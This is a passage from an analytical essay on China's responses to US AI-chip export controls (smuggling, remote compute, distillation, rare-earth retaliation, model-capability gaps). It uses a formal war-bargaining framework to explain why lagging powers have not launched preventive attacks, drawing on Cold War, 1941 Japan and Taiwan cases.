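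Weak demand and pandemic lockdowns explain the 9.8 percent fall in Chinese chip production in 2022 better than the export controls, which applied for less than three months of that year. China's market for chipmaking equipment is better evidence of the controls' effect. Domestic toolmakers had only 10 to 15 percent of that market before the controls, despite years of state support, and 35 percent by 2025. Growing subsidies and better tools must have contributed, but such a sudden change after years of reluctance to buy domestic equipment suggests that the fear of losing foreign suppliers mattered a great deal.

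The best evidence that China was held back is its continuing shortage of good AI chips, reflected in Huawei's price increase and developers' reliance on Nvidia for training. The October 2022 rules account for only part of the shortage. SMIC would have struggled to move far beyond 7 nanometres whatever form the later controls took, because China could not buy EUV machines even before those rules. Beijing has added to the shortage since 2025 by discouraging purchases from Nvidia. Chinese companies have coped with the shortage through smuggling, overseas data centres and more efficient training.

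## How else has China resisted the chip controls?

Chinese companies have stockpiled chips, bought smuggled ones, rented others abroad and trained models in ways that need less computing power. The Chinese government restricted exports of minerals that foreign manufacturers could not easily replace, and in 2025 this won concessions from Washington. No public evidence shows that the government considered attacking American chip or AI companies. Its intentions toward Taiwan are harder to judge, because the island's factories make most of the world's advanced chips, but Beijing might use force there for reasons unrelated to chips.

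### Stockpiles and smuggling

High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded DeepSeek, had bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before Washington restricted them in October 2022. Larger companies stocked up later. In August 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, including $4 billion for delivery in 2024. The October 2023 rules came before most of those chips were due. Stockpiled chips also become outdated quickly, because each new generation is much more powerful than the last.

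Estimates of how many chips are smuggled into China vary widely. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips in 2024, most likely about 140,000. The *Financial Times* reported that at least $1 billion of banned Nvidia chips reached China in the three months after the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025. In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any diversion. But in December, American prosecutors announced a case involving $160 million of H100s and H200s.

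Trade records also suggest smuggling. In the 15 months to June 2025, Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, at prices typical of AI servers, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion for the same trade. Stewart (2026), in the research group Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, says the gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips but is not proof. Two customs services can record the same goods differently when they pass through a third port. Some of the servers may also have contained H20s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China for most of that period.

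### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies also rented computing power abroad, which was legal and simpler than smuggling chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, decided in 2009 that supplying computing power over a network did not count as exporting the machines. It confirmed this in 2014, as Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts. A Chinese company could therefore use a chip in Indonesia that it could not import. Since November 2023, sellers have needed a license to supply such chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary, according to CM Trade Law (2026), so Chinese companies rented from foreign owners instead.

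On 19 November 2026 a new rule closed much of this gap. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, and BIS (2026) described the aim as bringing remote access into line with the existing controls on physical shipments. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main provisions:

- Anyone supplying advanced AI chips, anywhere in the world, needs a license if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.
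- The license requirement also applies when an owner later switches chips from permitted customers to Chinese ones.
- Data centres already providing this much power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license.
- Sellers now need a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned users. BIS cited the risk of diversion.

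"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a score of about 15,800, so roughly 760 H100s reach the limit. Nvidia's newer B300 scores about 60,000, so about 200 are enough.

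Data centres that share work over a network count together, which makes it harder to split a large order among several sites. A Chinese company could still rent a few hundred chips in each of several unconnected data centres. That would be enough to run finished models for customers, but training a leading model requires thousands of chips that constantly exchange data.

Chinese developers had come to depend heavily on renting chips, as shown by Moonshot, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models. *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) says the company was looking for Nvidia chips in European data centres early in November. According to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*, the company abandoned a $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia after BIS announced the rule.

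Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. Unnamed people familiar with the company expect that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). With releases a year apart, Moonshot's newest model would be six months old on average instead of three, which by itself would add about three months to its lag. The sources were forecasting a worst case when the rule was a week old and existing rentals could continue for almost three more months.

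### DeepSeek and cheaper training

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Its engineers responded by getting more out of the chips they had. DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, contains 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. V3 is a "mixture of experts", which sends each piece of text through only the most relevant parts of the model, so it uses about 37 billion parameters at a time.

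DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's H800s. To work around the slow connections between these chips, its engineers reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each one for moving data. They also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory of the usual 16-bit ones.

The V3 technical report gives a training cost of $5.576 million, which many people took as the whole cost of matching an American model. DeepSeek calculated this by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time, or about 57 days on 2,048 chips, by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek notes in the report that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out salaries and the price of the chips. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. DeepSeek later gave a cost of $294,000 for R1, the reasoning model that alarmed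 American investors in January 2025, but this covered only the extra training that turned V3 into R1.

DeepSeek's efficiency was still real. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that V3 roughly continued an existing fall in costs and matched American models that were seven to ten months older. Amodei favours strict controls and competes with DeepSeek, but his point about timing is important because AI gets cheaper so fast that a company some months behind can offer last year's abilities at a fraction of last year's price. Stewart reports that the price of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter over three years. At that rate, matching the best model of eight months ago now costs less than a fifth of what it did then.

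American companies can use the same efficiency methods, and DeepSeek publishes many of its own. These methods therefore help China cope with a chip shortage, but having more chips is still an advantage.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. If a strong model has solved a thousand hard programming problems, a developer can train a smaller model on those answers without repeating the trial and error that produced them. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University collected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for a model made by Alibaba. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes this case and also reports that companies were automating the process.

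Distillation is common and generally legal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models. In July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot of using distillation to copy Anthropic's technology, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, threatened sanctions. In September Anthropic disclosed that it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models that it linked to suspected distillation by Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026).

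Moonshot attributed the performance of its Kimi K3 model to changes in its own design, CTech reported. In a statement translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, China's commerce ministry replied that many American companies had also distilled Chinese models.

The two governments also disagree about how much distillation matters. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason China has narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, along with better engineering, data and model design. The most useful estimate is from DeepSeek's own researchers, who reportedly thought in October that their lag of three to six months would grow to about nine if they lost distillation entirely. If so, distillation saves them several months, which is a lot in this industry but far from the whole of their ability. The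 estimate is second-hand, and companies can rarely separate the effect of one source of training data from the others.

American developers have since added safeguards that make distillation harder. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026. One person told The Business Times that the safeguards had contributed to the delay, and that the remote-access rule could push the release into 2027. Distillation is also limited because it works best when someone else's model is better. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too heavily could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

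### How far behind are Chinese models?

In July 2026 the best Chinese model was about four to six months behind the best American ones, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026). The estimate, made just after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. K3's preliminary score of 155.5 fell between those of two American models released 4.4 and 5.3 months earlier. Comparing the trend in each country's best models gave a lag of 6.1 months. Epoch AI itself found an average lag of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14.

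The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a larger gap when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, estimating that the model was about eight months behind American ones. Its method, like the Epoch index's, comes from school testing. It gives each model an ability *a* and each task a difficulty *d*, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^(d − a)). CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then measures the lag as the time since American models reached the same ability.

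On CAISI's scale, V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 percent of the tasks on which V4 has an even chance.

Estimates of how far V4 trails American models depend heavily on the choice of tests. By DeepSeek's own results, V4 was comparable to American models only two months old. CAISI's estimate is more credible, even though CAISI works for the US government, one of the competitors, because it chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that developers could not have trained on. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at about 3 percent, but a small difference in scores can still mean a long delay. On one mathematics contest in CAISI's tests, for example, V4 scored 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 100.

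Hacking is a weaker area for Chinese models. In a joint British and American test, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models completed 28.5 (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model, one that anyone can download, was six to seven months behind at hacking. The leading open-weight models are Chinese.

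The overall gap has probably grown since July. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the Epoch index in November, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. That was about 14 points more than Claude Fable 5 scored in June, a gain that had been taking Moonshot's models roughly a year. The newsletter also estimates that the United States has received 72 percent of the world's new AI computing power since 2022, and China about 10 percent. A country whose best model is six months behind can be much further behind in the number of copies it can run.

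### Economic retaliation

China's first direct retaliation was against Micron, an American maker of memory chips. In March 2023 the Chinese internet regulator began a security review of the company's products, and in May it told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. Chinese customers could turn to Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea, so the ban did China little harm. It did not soften American policy, and the United States tightened the chip controls that October.

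In July 2023 China announced that it would require licenses to export gallium and germanium, metals used in some chips, radars and infrared lenses. It produced about 98 percent of the world's raw gallium. In December 2024, one day after Washington tightened the chip controls again, China banned sales of both metals to American buyers. Prices rose, but some metal still reached the United States through other countries. There is no sign that Washington relaxed any chip rule in response.

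China's 2025 rare-earth controls were much more effective. Rare earths are metals needed for the strong magnets in nearly every electric motor, and China refined about 90 percent of the world's supply. On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced large new tariffs, China began requiring licenses to export seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Carmakers soon ran short, and Ford shut a Chicago factory for a week.

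The two governments agreed in Geneva in May to cut their tariffs for 90 days, but each soon accused the other of breaking the deal. Washington complained that Chinese officials were holding back rare-earth export licenses, and it stopped sales of chip design software to China. After talks in London in June, China agreed to approve rare-earth exports faster and the United States lifted the software ban. This is the clearest case of Chinese retaliation changing an American chip control, although the control was only a few weeks old.

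In July Washington also agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 again. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the decision to the magnet agreement. But Nvidia had lobbied hard for this, and some officials believed that selling weaker chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. The rare-earth controls probably contributed but may not have been decisive.

The next round began on 29 September, when the United States extended its restrictions to companies at least half-owned by firms on the Entity List. On 9 October China announced that even foreign manufacturers would need its permission to export some goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths. It would review applications involving advanced chips case by case. Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff, but he and Xi Jinping agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October.

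Under that truce, the United States suspended the new ownership rule until 9 November 2026 and China suspended its October controls, as Squire Patton Boggs (2025) explains. China also promised general licenses to export rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users and their suppliers.

China also investigated American chip companies. It began an antitrust case against Nvidia in December 2024, a week after the new American controls, and started inquiries into American analog chips and Qualcomm in autumn 2025. According to the White House, China agreed in Busan to end its investigations of companies in the chip supply chain. The investigations gave Beijing something to trade away, but no American concession can be traced to them alone.

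Restricting rare earths worked where the Micron ban had failed because American factories had no other large supplier and would need years to develop one. This gave China a way to bargain over new restrictions, but not enough leverage to remove the main controls on AI chips and chipmaking machines, which the truce left in place. When Washington approved sales of the H200 to China in January 2026, it capped them at half the number sold in the United States, according to the Federal Register (2026). Washington announced the remote-access rule about a week after the Busan suspension was due to end, and days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen.

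### Did force enter the picture?

No public document or credible report shows Chinese leaders considering an attack on American chip companies, data centres or laboratories because of the export controls. Internal Chinese discussions are secret, so this absence is weaker evidence than the archives on Eisenhower's government. But in public, Chinese officials have consistently described the controls as unfair and futile, and threatened economic retaliation.

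In July 2023 Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, compared the controls to making a rival swim in an outdated swimsuit, and said that China would respond. When Xi met President Joe Biden that November, he said that suppressing Chinese technology would deprive the Chinese people of their right to development, according to China's account of the meeting. In March 2024 Xi told the Dutch prime minister that no force could stop China's scientific progress.

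In May 2022 Chen Wenling, the chief economist of a government-backed research centre in Beijing, said that China must seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions like those against Russia. Her remark is evidence that the idea existed in Chinese policy circles, but it is poor evidence of government plans, since she was not a military official, spoke before the October controls and was talking about sanctions much broader than chip controls.

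The timing of China's military activity does not match that of the chip controls. China held its largest exercises around Taiwan in August 2022, two months before the controls, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House, visited the island. Later exercises followed a Taiwanese president's stop in the United States, a presidential inauguration and speeches in Taipei. American agencies have also accused Chinese hackers of preparing to disrupt American power and water networks in a war. The agencies said in February 2024 that the hackers had been inside some networks for at least five years, so their campaign also began before the controls.

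### Do the controls make an attack on Taiwan more attractive?

TSMC's factories in Taiwan make about 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, including Nvidia's. If war or a blockade stopped production, American AI companies would lose their main supply of new chips. China, which already cannot buy the best ones, would lose less in AI. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argued in *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* (2025) that cutting China off from TSMC weakens one of China's reasons not to attack Taiwan. A government that thought it was losing the AI race could also attack or blockade Taiwan to slow the leader without attacking American territory.

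Capturing the factories would be much less useful to China than shutting them down. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave them inoperable because they depend on constant contact with foreign suppliers of materials, parts and software. In *Broken Nest* (2021), McKinney and Harris proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy the factories to make an invasion less attractive. This threat would deter China if it wanted TSMC's output, but not if it mainly wanted to deny that output to the United States.

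A war would also hurt China's wider economy. Research described by Stewart found that $15.20 of every $1,000 that China spends on final goods and services goes to chipmakers, compared with $5.70 in the United States. By that measure China is 2.7 times as exposed to a disruption in chip supplies. The measure includes chips made in China, so it overstates China's dependence on Taiwan. But Chinese factories also need foreign machines and materials, which a war would probably cut off.

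The controls affect what each side would lose in a war over Taiwan, and that effect changes over time. China still relies on imports for much of its chip industry, so it has reason to wait while its own suppliers improve. If they replace most foreign products, China will have less to lose from a war. The United States is also reducing its dependence on Taiwan by bringing TSMC factories to Arizona, which could make the island's chips a less valuable target but also give Americans less reason to defend it.

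The controls have probably slightly reduced what China would lose in a war over Taiwan, but this is an inference from trade and technology, with no direct evidence from Chinese decisions. Beijing claimed Taiwan for decades before TSMC existed, and its leaders discuss it in terms of sovereignty and national unity. They would have to weigh any gain in AI against the risks of war with the United States, nuclear escalation and a failed invasion. Chips are more likely to influence when China acts, or whether it chooses a blockade over an invasion, than to be the reason it goes to war.

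## Why did none of the three choose force?

In all three cases, an attack would probably have harmed the attacker far more than it could have helped. The risk of nuclear retaliation was enough to rule one out for the Soviet Union in 1983 and for China after 2022. It was a weaker reason for American restraint in 1957, when good alternatives, doubts about whether an attack would succeed and moral objections mattered more.

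### The commitment problem

War destroys things that both sides want, so there should always be a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) asked why governments sometimes fail to reach one. To get a better deal, they may bluff about their strength or determination, and then misjudge each other. They may also be unable to trust each other to keep a deal. This is called a commitment problem, and it can cause war even when both sides know all the facts.

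Suppose two countries share something worth 1 a year, and each has an even chance of winning a war today. The winner would take everything, but the fighting would permanently destroy a tenth of it, so a war now is worth 0.45 a year to each country (half of 0.9). Next year one country's chance of winning will rise to 80 percent. From then on it will insist on at least 0.72 a year (80 percent of 0.9), because it could expect that much from fighting, leaving its declining rival with 0.28 at most.

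Even if the rising country handed over everything this year as compensation, the declining country would expect 2.25 over five years from fighting now and only 2.12 from keeping the peace. Both countries would be better off if the rising one could credibly promise its rival a larger share in later years. But once it was stronger, it would have every reason to break that promise, and nobody could enforce it.

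As Fearon explains, the declining country in this example fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, rather than a future attack. Iraq would have gained a great deal of bargaining power from controlling so much oil after it seized Kuwait in 1990, though nobody expected it to invade the United States. In 1914 Russia might have calmed Austria and Germany by promising restraint in the Balkans after its army had grown, but Fearon thinks the promise was not worth making because it would have been so obviously unenforceable.

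The size and speed of the shift both matter. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) showed that war follows when power shifts in a single period by more than the two sides would save by not fighting. In the simplest version, where a war would destroy a share *d* of the prize, a government that cares almost as much about the future as about the present will fight if its rival's chance of winning is about to rise by more than *d*/(1 − *d*). If war would destroy a tenth of the prize, the threshold is about 11 percentage points, and the rise in the example was 30. If the rival's chance rose only from 50 to 55 percent, the declining country could still keep about half the prize and would have no reason to fight.

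If the same 30-point shift took 20 years instead of one, the rising country would have 20 years to make concessions, and its rival could wait to see whether the forecast came true.

Powell's formula suggests why nuclear weapons discourage preventive war. If war would destroy half the prize, the rising country's chance of winning would have to increase by more than 100 percentage points for a preventive war to make sense, which is impossible. But the formula assumes that a later war would hurt the rising country just as badly, so that it has a reason to leave its weaker rival something. A perfect missile shield would remove that reason. Soviet leaders therefore had more to fear from a working version of SDI than from an ordinary lag in missiles.

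A rising state can reduce the danger by limiting its new strength or sharing it. Fearon points out that European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains, which made the rivals less tempted to attack. Reagan's offer to share SDI technology was similar in spirit, but Gorbachev did not believe it, which was another instance of the commitment problem.

### A simple rule for when an attack pays

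A lagging power is not choosing between war and doing nothing, because it can also race, build countermeasures, find substitutes or bargain. The rule below compares an attack with these peaceful responses. It is an illustration, not a published estimate:

An attack pays only if (*s* − *q*) × *L* > *C*.

- *s* is the chance that an attack removes the gap.
- *q* is the chance that peaceful responses remove it.
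- *L* is the loss to the country if the gap stays.
- *C* is the extra cost of attacking, compared with the cost of the peaceful responses. It includes the risk of retaliation and a wider war.

If the country responds peacefully, the gap remains with probability 1 − *q*, so the expected loss from the gap is (1 − *q*) × *L*. If it attacks, the expected loss from the gap is (1 − *s*) × *L*, but the attack adds a further loss of *C*. Attacking therefore reduces the expected loss from the gap by (*s* − *q*) × *L*, and is worthwhile only if that reduction is larger than *C*.

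Suppose that everything the country has at stake, including its survival, is worth 1. An attack has a 60 percent chance of removing the gap (*s* = 0.6), peaceful responses have a 50 percent chance (*q* = 0.5), and the country would lose a fifth of that value if the gap lasted (*L* = 0.2). The expected gain from attacking rather than responding peacefully is (0.6 − 0.5) × 0.2 = 0.02. If the attack carried even a 3 percent risk of a nuclear war that destroyed everything, the expected loss from that risk alone would be 0.03, which exceeds the gain, so the country would be better off not attacking.

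The gain is small because peaceful responses would often have worked anyway. If they had only a 10 percent chance of working, the gain would rise to 0.10. It can never exceed *L*, even if the attack is certain to succeed and peaceful responses are certain to fail. If peaceful responses are more likely to work than the attack, no loss is large enough to justify attacking.

The commitment problem affects both *L* and *q*. If the leader could credibly promise not to exploit its lead, the lagging power would lose less by staying behind, and bargaining would be more likely to succeed.

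*C* can also fall when peace is expensive. Powell describes a separate cause of war in which a state fights because deterring its rival forever would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat. Eisenhower worried about this in September 1953, a month after a Soviet thermonuclear test. In a memo to Dulles quoted by RAND, he wrote that the cost of an endless arms race might "drive us to war" or into some kind of dictatorship. He wondered whether the United States would then have a duty to future generations to start the war at the best moment.

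Leaders do not calculate like this, and the rule is a great simplification. It assumes that an attack either closes the gap or leaves it unchanged, although most attacks would only delay the rival. A delay is valuable if the attacker can use it to catch up. The rule also leaves out how uncertain each number is, and a leader who badly overestimates *s* may attack when the true gain is negative.

### The three cases compared

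Each row of the table shows which part of the rule it affects.

| Factor | United States after Sputnik | Soviet Union after SDI | China after the 2022 controls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retaliation (*C*) | About 50 Soviet bombers able to reach the United States; Soviet forces able to attack Western Europe | Thousands of American warheads, many on submarines | Several thousand American warheads, against a few hundred Chinese ones |
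| Time available (*q*) | Perhaps two to five years before Soviet missiles became a serious danger | About nine years or more before any shield | Years, with no known date at which the lag would become decisive |
| Cheap alternatives (*q* and *C*) | Bomber alerts; missiles already in development | Countermeasures costing far less than a Soviet shield; arms control | Stockpiles, rented chips and efficient training; pressure through rare earths; domestic chips, though these were expensive |
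| Something to destroy (*s*) | Rocket factories and launch sites, not all of them located | Laboratories and test sites, but no shield | Chip factories in several countries, but the controls themselves were rules |
| Certainty of the threat (*L*) | Proven rockets, but an unknown number of missiles | A shield that might never work | Certain loss of the best chips, with uncertain military effects |

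American officials had reasons besides retaliation to think an attack would go badly. In February 1955 a Pentagon study group estimated that an atomic offensive would kill 60 million people in the Soviet bloc. But the group could not promise that the offensive would destroy the Soviet nuclear force, partly because the United States did not know enough about the airfields to which Soviet bombers might disperse. The group also doubted that allied armies could hold Central Europe for more than a month or two. Eisenhower thought that even if the United States won, it would lack the resources to occupy the Soviet Union. All this made *s* low and *C* high, even without counting the damage from Soviet bombs on American cities.

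The American alternatives were also good, so an attack would have had to do better than a response that was likely to work.

In the Soviet case, *L* was very uncertain. A perfect shield would have been a disaster for Moscow, but Soviet scientists did not expect one soon. There was also little to destroy. Bombing laboratories would have killed scientists and delayed the work, but the United States would have had strong reason to rebuild them with a larger budget.

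China's position was unusual because its immediate problem was American export controls. Destroying an American chip company would not have repealed them or supplied China with chips. Sabotage or an attack might have slowed American AI but would not have helped Chinese factories make better processors, while waiting gave them time to improve.

The threat of nuclear retaliation was probably enough to keep the Soviet Union and China from using force, so their cases are weak evidence of whether good alternatives would have been enough without it. The American case is more informative, although *q* looks higher in hindsight than it did to frightened officials in November 1957.

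### Other explanations

Governments may race because racing benefits the people who recommend it. This explains a lot about what the three countries built. Soviet ministries used SDI to win funding for existing projects, and Chinese chipmakers gained customers when Nvidia lost sales.

This explanation is much less helpful for understanding why nobody attacked. The US Air Force gained more than any other service from a larger bomber and missile force, but it also included many of the strongest supporters of preventive war. In August 1953 its chief of staff, Nathan Twining, presented a study warning that the country would soon be in a "militarily unmanageable" position. In May 1954, a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff told Eisenhower that the United States should consider deliberately provoking a war before the Soviet Union had many hydrogen bombs.

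According to RAND, Truman and Eisenhower rejected preventive war mainly because of the moral objection to striking first. General Matthew Ridgway, the Army's chief of staff, said that the study group's idea would be "abhorrent to the great mass of American people". In a 1954 Gallup poll, fewer than 14 percent of Americans agreed that the United States should attack the Soviet Union while it was still ahead in nuclear weapons, and 75 percent disagreed.

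In the late 1940s, most opponents of preventive war did not know how weak the United States was, so their moral arguments cannot have been a cover for that weakness. The country had only 13 atomic bombs in July 1947, and Truman himself had been shocked that April to learn how small the stockpile was. Some of the generals who favoured war knew about the weakness and favoured war anyway.

Eisenhower considered preventive war despite his moral objections. In June 1954 he asked the National Security Council whether the United States should get ready to fight the Soviet Union, and said he had never raised the question facetiously. The following January he approved a policy that rejected preventive war. His objections were practical as well as moral, and no record cleanly separates the two.

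Legal objections were probably weaker. In *The Implications of Preemptive and Preventive War Doctrines*, Gray (2007) reads the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter broadly enough to allow preventive attacks. He accepts that on this reading the law does not really constrain a state's use of force. Most lawyers read the Charter more narrowly, but a government that wants to attack can choose Gray's interpretation. The Soviet Union invaded Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, so respect for international law probably does not explain its restraint over SDI.

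Domestic politics does not explain restraint in all three cases. Eisenhower wrote in his diary in January 1956 that a surprise attack on the Soviet Union seemed impossible unless Congress declared war in a secret session. Soviet and Chinese leaders had no such obstacle, but they also held back. Public pressure does help to explain why the United States raced as hard as it did, since after Sputnik Eisenhower's critics mostly demanded more missiles and a bigger space programme, not a war.

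Doubt about the rival's technology mattered most for SDI. If the shield had only a one in ten chance of working, Soviet planners could reasonably treat *L* as a tenth of the loss they would suffer from a working shield. Doubt mattered less after Sputnik, since the rocket had flown, and hardly at all in China, since Nvidia's chips obviously worked. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) similarly argues that a rival in AI is less likely to attack if it doubts that a decisive lead is possible or expects to catch up later.

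Uncertainty can also make an attack more likely. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) models a state deciding whether to invest in a new military capability. If a rival can see the investment, the threat of a preventive attack deters the state from investing, and peace prevails. If the state can hide the investment, the rival may attack without conclusive evidence that the state has invested.

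SDI fits only part of this model. The United States announced the programme on television and debated its budget in public, so Moscow could watch it. But the threat of a preventive attack did not deter Washington, presumably because it was not credible. Soviet bomber and missile forces in the 1950s were much harder to see, and if the model is right, this secrecy made an American attack more likely. The U-2 flights showed Eisenhower how few bombers there were, and therefore probably also made war less likely.

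### When force came closer

#### China's nuclear programme, 1963–64

The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme before China tested a bomb. The National Security Archive (2001), which publishes declassified documents, reported that President Kennedy and his advisers discussed bombing and covert paramilitary operations. In July 1963 Kennedy told his negotiator in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the programme or accept American action. Khrushchev said China was still years from becoming a nuclear power, and Harriman soon dropped the subject.

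That December the Joint Chiefs reported that an attack with conventional weapons was feasible, but recommended considering nuclear ones. China had no nuclear weapons, so *C* was lower than in the three main cases, though still considerable. Officials worried that an unprovoked attack would alienate allies and encourage other countries to launch their own. They hoped that a joint operation with Moscow would reduce the political damage.

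The chance of success was poor. The test site at Lop Nor was more than 1,000 miles from any base the United States might have used. A State Department planner warned in an April 1964 paper that nobody could be sure of having found every production site. In September a Defense Department official argued that bombing two main installations might set the programme back two to five years. The planner replied that one attack would not be enough, and that American nuclear superiority would deter China even after it had a bomb. If he was right, both *s* and *L* were small.

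President Lyndon Johnson's advisers rejected unprovoked American action that month but remained open to a joint attack with the Soviet Union. The Soviet ambassador showed no interest, and China tested its first bomb on 16 October. Documents in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001) show that the test surprised American scientists, who had expected the bomb to use plutonium rather than uranium-235. An attack based on their assumptions might have left the source of that uranium untouched.

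The fear also turned out to be exaggerated. Kennedy had thought that Mao might be willing to sacrifice hundreds of millions of Chinese lives. But China built a small deterrent and did not use it to coerce its neighbours, as RAND notes.

#### The Soviet Union and China, 1969

By 1969 the Soviet Union was considering an attack on China's nuclear sites. Border fighting in March had killed dozens of soldiers. Prebeck (1993) says in *Preventive Attack in the 1990s?* that repeated clashes brought the two countries to the brink of a preventive war. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to a Soviet strike on Chinese nuclear facilities.

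China had tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967 but had few ways to deliver one, so the Soviet Union risked much less retaliation than it would from the United States in 1983. It also had more to lose by waiting, because it shared a long, disputed border with a hostile country of about 800 million people. The two armies were already fighting, so an attack would have expanded a conflict instead of starting one.

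The Chinese and Soviet premiers met in Beijing in September, and border talks began in October. Historians disagree about whether Moscow was bluffing. Either way, the threat seems to have made bargaining more promising, which raised *q* and weakened the case for carrying out the threat.

#### Japan and the oil embargo, 1941

Of these cases, Japan's decision to attack the United States in December 1941 most closely resembles an attack by a lagging power. Japan had been fighting in China since 1937 and moved troops into southern Indochina in July 1941. The United States froze Japanese assets, which soon stopped almost all sales of American oil to Japan. Most of Japan's oil had come from the United States. Its reserves would last perhaps two years, and they shrank with every month of negotiation.

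Washington wanted Japan to withdraw from China, and Japan refused. The alternative was to seize the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies, and Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor to keep it from interfering. American shipyards were about to make the naval balance much worse for Japan, so waiting looked even more dangerous.

Japan's situation in 1941 differed from the three peaceful cases in nearly every part of the rule. Japanese leaders saw almost no peaceful way to get enough oil on terms they would accept, so *q* was close to zero. They thought *L* was enormous, because without fuel they would lose their empire as well as the war in China. The United States had no nuclear weapons at the time, and Japan could capture and use the oil fields. With invented values of *s* = 0.3, *q* = 0.05 and *L* = 0.8, the gain from attacking is 0.2, ten times as large as in the earlier example,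 so an attack can look worthwhile even when it will probably fail.

It was still a terrible decision, and Fearon lists it among cases of miscalculation because Japanese leaders underestimated how willing the United States was to fight a long war. They had also made their position worse by refusing to leave China. A government can have a low *q* because it will not accept the peaceful solutions on offer.

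*An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) uses Japan and Germany in the Second World War as evidence against the standard models of Fearon and Powell, which predict that a rising state will avoid war because its power will grow if it waits. Both countries were weak but rising. A possible answer is that the oil embargo turned Japan from a rising state into a declining one. This fits the timing, though Japan had been at war in China for four years before the embargo.

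The American chip controls resemble the oil embargo on Japan in that both cut off a rival from something it could not easily make. But Japan's ships needed a continuing supply of oil, while China's data centres could keep running on the chips they already had. China could also still rent some computing power, make weaker chips and wait for better ones. It could not expect to capture Taiwan's chip factories in working order, whereas Japan had expected to capture oil fields, and it faced a rival with nuclear weapons.

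### The problem with choosing peaceful cases

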